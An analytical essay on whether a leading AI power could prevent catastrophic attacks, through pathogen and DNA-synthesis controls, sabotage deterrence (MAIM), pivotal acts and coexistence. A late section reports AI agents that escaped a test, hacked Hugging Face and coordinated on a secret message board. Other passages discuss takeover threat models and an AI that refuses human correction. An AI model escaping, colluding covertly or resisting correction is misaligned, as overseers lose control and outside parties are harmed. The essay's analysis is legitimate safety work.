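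It would also be hard to know whether the system worked. Bleek counts only two known attempts by non-state groups to make and spread biological weapons through the air or to use anthrax: Aum's and the 2001 US anthrax letters. Two cases are far too few to train an AI on, or to show that it catches 99.9% of plotters rather than 90%. The leader could test it with staged plots, but real plotters might behave differently. A more capable AI would draw better conclusions from the same evidence, but it couldn't tell a plotter from an ordinary researcher if both had so far done exactly the same things.

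In Bostrom's scenario where nuclear weapons are easy to make, he expects that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The screening stage alone would flag a hundred innocent people per plotter if about 8,000 people, one in a million, were plotting. With 100 plotters, the ratio would be 80 times higher.

### Controlling materials instead of watching people

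A government can avoid most of these false alarms by monitoring the few things an attacker needs, such as synthetic DNA. Most people never order it, so they wouldn't be screened. If a million customers ordered it each year (an illustrative figure), a check that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms. Screening the whole world would produce 80 times as many, even though its false-alarm rate is a hundred times lower.

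Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Bostrom suggests going further by having only a few closely monitored providers make synthetic DNA, so that people could not buy their own machines. He also proposes licences for amateur biology, background checks on staff in some laboratories, and stricter rules on whom biotechnology suppliers may sell to.

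Aum's history gives some support to this approach, because the possibility of a purchase record seems to have protected people from the cult's bacterial attacks better than the police did. Aum chose not to order bacteria from legitimate collections, apparently because it feared that police could trace the purchase after an attack. It looked for less reliable sources and failed to get a dangerous strain, which is the most likely reason that nobody died in those attacks.

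Current rules on DNA orders have large gaps. Many of the biggest suppliers screen orders, but mostly by choice. In 2024 the US government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen. The policy did not cover buyers who use private money, and in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace it. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. Suppliers that screen have to pay for it and can lose customers to those that don't, and lax rules in one country can weaken everyone's protection. A binding rule in all the countries that make DNA would help more than better screening software in one of them.

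AI developers can also restrict access to their models by refusing dangerous requests, monitoring accounts and giving the full biological capabilities only to approved scientists, much as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their cyber models. The novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues used models without biology filters, so the public versions might have helped them less. But the leader controls only its own models, and comparable open ones follow within a year. Restricting models would therefore give governments some months to set up controls on materials, which keep working when someone releases a new model.

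These controls fail if the dangerous technology uses things found everywhere, like the glass and batteries in Bostrom's story. Bostrom regards the controls as partial and possibly temporary protection. They still look like the better place to start for pathogens, because laboratory work takes specialised supplies. This is even more true of mirror bacteria, which only a few very well-equipped laboratories could attempt to make.

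### Liberty and abuse of power

Most objections to the High-tech Panopticon concern what would happen if it worked, and Bostrom lists several. A despot could use it to crush any rebellion, a majority could force its beliefs on everyone else, and people who know that every remark is recorded might stop saying anything unusual. A world government strong enough to impose surveillance everywhere could also fall under the control of a bad ideology, with no other country left to show a better way.

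Bostrom replies that he is giving one reason for such powers, not a final verdict. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique based on the value of liberty, had accused him of offering a one-size-fits-all cure, but the critic conceded in the discussion below it that this wording was sloppy. He also suggests that the system could require consent from several independent bodies before anyone used it, and that software could hide everything except the facts an investigator needed. A system designed carefully in calm times might even prevent a harsher one that a government would build in a panic.

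This answer is reasonable for a democracy choosing between two surveillance systems but less convincing for an AI leader. Independent bodies restrain a government because they have power that it lacks, such as control of money, courts or votes. A leader whose AI could replace most of its officials and soldiers would depend less on these bodies. A larger lead would make the surveillance easier to run and its misuse harder to stop.

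Bostrom also notes that such a system would take many years to build, while an attack might come with only hours or days of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. A leader who is a few months ahead would have to start building before knowing whether the danger was real, and future governments would be able to switch the system on.

### Capability, authority and reach

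Aum would be easier to catch today. Different police forces held separate pieces of the evidence, and an AI that read the complaints, the lawyers' reports and the records of chemical purchases together would very probably have put the cult at the top of a list of suspects. A lead in AI gives a state better warnings, but it doesn't make officials act on them. In Aum's case, someone would still have had to test the samples from 1993 and enter the compound in 1994.

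A leading state therefore has most of the capability it needs to find a group of Aum's size inside its own borders. It may still fail to pay attention to the group or lack the legal authority to act, since the best time to act is before anyone has committed a serious crime. It may not have the capability to find two or three careful people. No state has shown that it can find nearly all such groups, and real plots are so rare that this would be hard to prove. A leading company has even less authority than a state. It can close a customer's account and call the police, but it can't search a laboratory, arrest anyone, or see people who use a different model.

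The limited reach of a state's policing matters most when the weapon spreads from person to person. The United States has about 4% of the world's population. If 100 plotters were spread across the world in proportion to population, perfect policing in the United States would stop about four of them, and a pathogen released by any of the others could still arrive by plane. Bostrom writes that a state refusing to install safeguards against such a weapon would resemble a failed state that shelters terrorists. He adds that one superpower could in principle impose the safeguards on everyone in an emergency.

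That brings the leader close to the world domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, even if it only wants to be safe. It would also have to deal with countries that can retaliate. If the leader were the United States, these would include the other eight nuclear-armed states, which have about two-fifths of the world's people and would not readily let American officials police their laboratories. The leader could overpower many of the states without nuclear weapons, but an invasion to arrest three people would be very costly and might alert them and lead them to attack sooner, as the expected raid did with Aum.

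The leader would probably achieve more through persuasion. It could give every DNA supplier free screening software, pay poorer countries to inspect their own laboratories, and share warnings with rival governments, which would also lose millions of people in a pandemic. Better AI would make all of these measures cheaper, but other governments would have to agree to them. Most of the work could start without an AI lead.

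## Using a lead to stop rival or hostile AI systems

An AI leader could try to stop others from building AI that could help with an attack, or shut down any that was already running. If it succeeded, it would have far less to police. Yudkowsky's pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else, is the extreme version. If it worked, weaker actors would never get the weapons that advanced AI might design, and the offense–defense balance for those weapons would hardly matter. But the leader would first have to win a conflict with the other AI projects and the states behind them, and that conflict would have its own offense–defense balance.

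### Would the leader act in time?

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* optimistically assumes that developers learn to build AI that reliably follows its owners' orders. He expects a fairly slow takeoff, in which the first such AI can't make swarms of tiny robots to melt its rivals' chips. It would have to hack into and sabotage other projects, then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge might not have the nerve to try. So more and more governments and companies would get AI that can improve itself.

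Herd compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if nobody attacked, but anyone who waits may lose everything. Sooner or later, one owner tells its AI to hide, build factories underground or in space, improve itself there, and strike once it has a working weapon. Herd thinks the first to do this would probably win. The nuclear powers have avoided a similar disaster so far, but there are only nine of them. If each owner had an independent one-in-1,000 chance per year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack in a decade would be 9% with nine owners, 63% with 100, and almost 100% with 1,000.

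One reader objected that Herd couldn't claim both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. An attacker who wins can stop everyone else from building AI, which would make a pivotal act possible. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker can't keep its victory, because someone will build a new AI and displace it. Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve for both. But he answered that a successful act can still be difficult and bloody, so decent people will put it off, while someone more selfish will have less trouble giving the order. After the discussion, he changed his forecast and expected the first groups with such AI to attempt a pivotal act even if it was risky.

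The leader would be the first able to stop rival or hostile AI systems, since its AI reaches every level of capability before anyone else's. How long it can safely wait to act depends on how many months ahead it is. If stopping a rival takes three months, a leader seven months ahead has four months to decide. If it starts later than that, the rival could strike before it finishes. A leader two months ahead never has a safe opportunity, however determined it is.

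However, the leader and the worst actor may not have the same attacks to choose from. Herd's examples include using faked messages to set off a nuclear exchange and dropping objects from orbit. Someone who doesn't care how many people die can use these methods, but a leader that wants to protect people can't use them without causing the disaster it hopes to prevent. The leader could set aside some of its hesitation, such as its fear of breaking the law. But if the only attacks that work would kill millions, it can't protect the world by attacking. The offense–defense balance then still matters, because it determines whether a less destructive attack becomes possible before someone carries out a worse one.

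### Can well-behaved AI protect the world?

A leader might instead let other AI systems exist and use its own to defend against the dangerous ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that this would work. According to a summary of his 2022 essay, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, attackers may have the advantage, people may not trust the good AI enough to let it act, and the good AI may lack resources. He also sees a need to prevent uncontrolled AI from being created at all. Herd notes that Byrnes focuses on an AI that starts a full nuclear war before society has strengthened its defenses. Herd thinks this less likely, because he expects the first powerful AI systems to obey their owners, and the owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

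A larger lead would help with a lack of resources. It would help less against an AI that tricked states into firing their nuclear weapons, because the weapons already exist and even a large lead may not give the leader the capability to stop them. A leader that doesn't trust its own AI has a different problem, because it may hold back capabilities it already has. If a hostile AI can spread through a network in ten minutes and a committee needs an hour to approve each response, the leader could remove the committee and let its AI respond alone. One of the extreme measures Byrnes considers is a friendly AI that does not let people correct it. The leader would then respond much faster, but if it was wrong about the AI's intentions, it would have no way to recover.

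The law may also hold a defender back. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, point out that a hostile AI can break into any server it likes and pay people with stolen money, while a well-behaved one has to obey the same laws as its owner. They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take:

| Legal form | What would limit it |
|---|---|
| Security company | Few legal options outside its clients' own computers |
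| Police | Must wait for a crime, and can act only on its own state's territory |
| Army | Usually can't act against its own citizens, and action abroad may start a war |
| Security service | Can act in secret, but discovery may lead to escalation |
| Sovereign, an AI that performs the functions of a state | The constitution, and perhaps the need for a democratic mandate |

A hostile AI that gained power only by manipulating people might never break a law, so the police would have no grounds to stop it. Obeying the law also has advantages, such as public credibility, legitimate funding and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin do not claim that the disadvantages of obeying the law always outweigh these advantages.

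A government could relax many of the legal limits, and a company could hand its AI to a government with more freedom to use it. But Barten and Martin warn that looser rules could threaten citizens. They also imagine a public backlash so strong that an AI would have to take over the world before it could operate even slightly outside the law. A leader that set out only to be safe might therefore have to rule other people to escape the legal limits.

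Their other argument concerns capability. As in Tyre's adverse selection, a hostile AI may need to win in only one domain, such as biology or cyberattack. Barten and Martin favor several imperfect layers of defense, which work very well if the attacker has to get through all of them. With five independent layers that each stop 80% of attempts, about one attempt in 3,000 succeeds. But if the attacker can try five separate domains and needs to win in only one, it has a 23% chance of success even when the defense in each holds 95% of the time. To cut that to 1%, the defense in every domain would have to hold 99.8% of the time.

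No change in the law would fix this. A larger lead would help defend well-maintained software but might not help at all against mirror bacteria, so the leader has a strong reason to stop hostile AI systems before they can attack.

### Sabotage before the lead becomes decisive

Other states may act before a leader gains a decisive advantage, because they can see what it might do with one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. If every state expected sabotage, each would have a reason not to make such a bid. The paper calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

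Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), it disables a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers. This could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They think it could also leave nobody in control of the resulting AI, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

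A state that detected a recursion would start with covert sabotage, then move on to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres, and eventually attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Going step by step gives the other side chances to back down. To make the system more stable, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals verify what they are doing.

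Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is currently easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in buildings so large and hot that a state can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The leader could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from its AI research.

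A leader has to get through a period when its lead is still small and sabotage could erase it. Suppose a project is seven months ahead and an attack destroys data centres that take nine months to replace. The project is now two months behind. Its AI might have been able to defeat any attack a year later, but the rival only had to damage the data centres before then. So even if the offense–defense balance stops mattering once someone has a large lead, the balance between sabotage and protection affects whether anyone gets one.

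The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, is less confident in sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that it would probably delay a project without stopping it. Developers could notice tampering with a model and go back to an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and AI hardware may be spread across many places and owners. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. If sabotage slowed the two sides equally, the leader would stay ahead. MAIM therefore seems more likely to slow AI projects than to stop them, unless states are willing to bomb data centres.

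### Would a rival take the risk?

A rival has to decide whether to act against the leader before it knows how the leader would use its power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this as a game in which the leader can signal good intentions, and the rival then either starts a preventive conflict or lets the leader gain a decisive advantage. A simple version shows why the leader would find it harder to reassure a rival that could sabotage it with small losses. Suppose the rival would lose 100 units if the leader abused its power and took away the rival's sovereignty, 20 if it fought a preventive war, and 2 if it used sabotage, and that either war or sabotage would certainly stop the leader. The rival would prefer war to waiting only if it thought the chance of abuse was above 20%, but it would prefer sabotage to waiting at any chance above 2%.

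The rival would feel less pressure to act now if it could still retaliate later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike makes sense only if the prize is worth more than [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π. π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is the loss the attacker incurs either way. If *D* is 100 and *I* is negligible, the prize must exceed 900 when π is 10%, but only about 11 when π is 90%. In the paper's model of the AI race, the loser can't retaliate, so the rival can't safely wait.

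That assumption is probably too strong for a rival with missile submarines. If the leader's AI couldn't find the submarines, the rival could tolerate a larger AI lead than a state without nuclear weapons could. The rival's secure second strike might therefore make it easier for the leader to build up its lead, but limit what the leader could do with it.

States may also fail to act because they don't believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that neither the United States nor China is likely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. They expect any MAIM regime to be temporary, because better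 chips and algorithms will keep changing what states have to monitor.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. They also expect attitudes to change, as attitudes to nuclear deterrence did, an idea that would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their argument is persuasive for spying and hacking, but less so for bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country, the kind of attack most likely to remove a lead for long.

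### Seeing how far ahead a rival is

The main criticism of MAIM is that states can't reliably tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold makes this argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter as much and leaves little physical evidence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed far less money and hardware than its American competitors.

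A state could make a disastrous mistake either by attacking a rival that was only stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service or by missing the breakthrough that mattered. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival has begun a recursion. An intelligence agency detects it 90% of the time, but also raises a false alarm in 10% of the years when there isn't one. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. A government that waited for better evidence would act on fewer false alarms, but it might run out of time.

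Another problem, according to Arnold, is the number of places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models when he wrote. Spying can also make the rivalry worse, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory's progress can often steal its secrets too. And if each side believes the other is about to attack its AI project, both have a reason to attack first.

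*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that whether the threat of sabotage keeps the peace depends on how well states can see each other's progress, how well they can sabotage it, and the "breakout time" a dangerous project needs. For example, a state that needs two months to notice a recursion, one to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage would act in time if the rival's breakout took six months, but not if it took three. Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years for a recursion to produce superintelligence, while another critic, David Abecassis, argues that it could take days or weeks. A fast takeoff therefore helps the leader by making a lead in months worth more and by leaving rivals less time for sabotage.

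Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections would reduce the problem. MIRI finds this circular because a state would have to threaten sabotage to get the inspections, but without inspections it couldn't see the activity well enough to make the threat credible.

MIRI would rather set the limit much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. This partly answers Arnold. If states ban the hardware itself, they no longer have to infer from it how capable someone's AI is, because a stockpile of chips breaks the rule whatever its purpose. However, everyone would give up or delay some of AI's benefits, and states would have to keep tightening the limit as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

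### Controlling one's own AI

The argument so far assumes that the leader's AI does what the leader wants. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did not do what OpenAI wanted: they escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and later confirmed that it was also examining what the models had done in OpenAI's own network. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a separate report by the independent research groups METR and Redwood Research on how the agents used a secret message board to work together.

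OpenAI had time to notice the problem. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company found that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months before the attack, and concluded that it was as much an alignment failure as a security failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from tests.

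Paul Christiano, who doubted that a small group could outpace the rest of the world, is now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover. The main differences were that they did not see humans as obstacles to overcome or aim to seize full control. Those differences are large, so the incident is weak evidence that AI will try to take over. It is much better evidence that a leading AI company could lose control of its own models after weeks of warnings.

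A lead protects its holder only if the holder controls its own systems. If it loses control, the lead endangers everyone, because nobody has an equally capable AI to defend with. Suppose the leader's AI is 16 times as capable as the next best and turns against people defended only by the next best. By the earlier threshold, they can hold out only if *b* is above 16. A leader that skips safety work to stay ahead may therefore be strengthening an AI that could become its own most dangerous opponent.

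### Several powers at once

If no leader can safely stop everyone else, several powers may have to live with one another's AI. They could do so without a ruler above them if each expected the others to catch and punish an attacker. Suppose a power gains 10 units from an attack if it gets away with it, but loses 90 if the others catch and punish it. The attack isn't worth trying once the chance of getting caught exceeds 10%.

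Large attacks are hard to hide because they take many steps, and the defenders need to notice only one. If an attack takes 20 steps and each has an independent 10% chance of giving it away, the defenders have an 88% chance of noticing it. Plots that involve many people are riskier still, since any of them might talk. The attacker's need to avoid mistakes at every step partly offsets its advantage in choosing where to strike.

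Deterrence works only if the victims survive in good enough shape to punish the attacker, they know whom to punish, and the attacker cares about being punished. A pathogen without a cure could leave the victims unable to retaliate, and an AI indifferent to its own survival might not care about punishment. Herd thinks a handful of governments with superintelligent AI could survive together for some time, but not indefinitely unless the AI systems devise better ways to cooperate than people have. If an AI could do most of its preparation in a hidden factory and leave only three steps exposed, the chance of detection would fall to 27%. That would still deter the attacker above, but an attacker that valued control of the world at 90 units would be deterred only if the chance of detection exceeded 50%.

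Coexistence therefore depends on the offense–defense balance, because defenses have to be good enough for the victims to survive a first attack. Coexistence also becomes less stable if one power gets very far ahead. The others might catch the leader preparing an attack, but they could do little to punish it. They would have to rely on any threats they could still make, such as nuclear retaliation, or on arrangements made while the lead was small.
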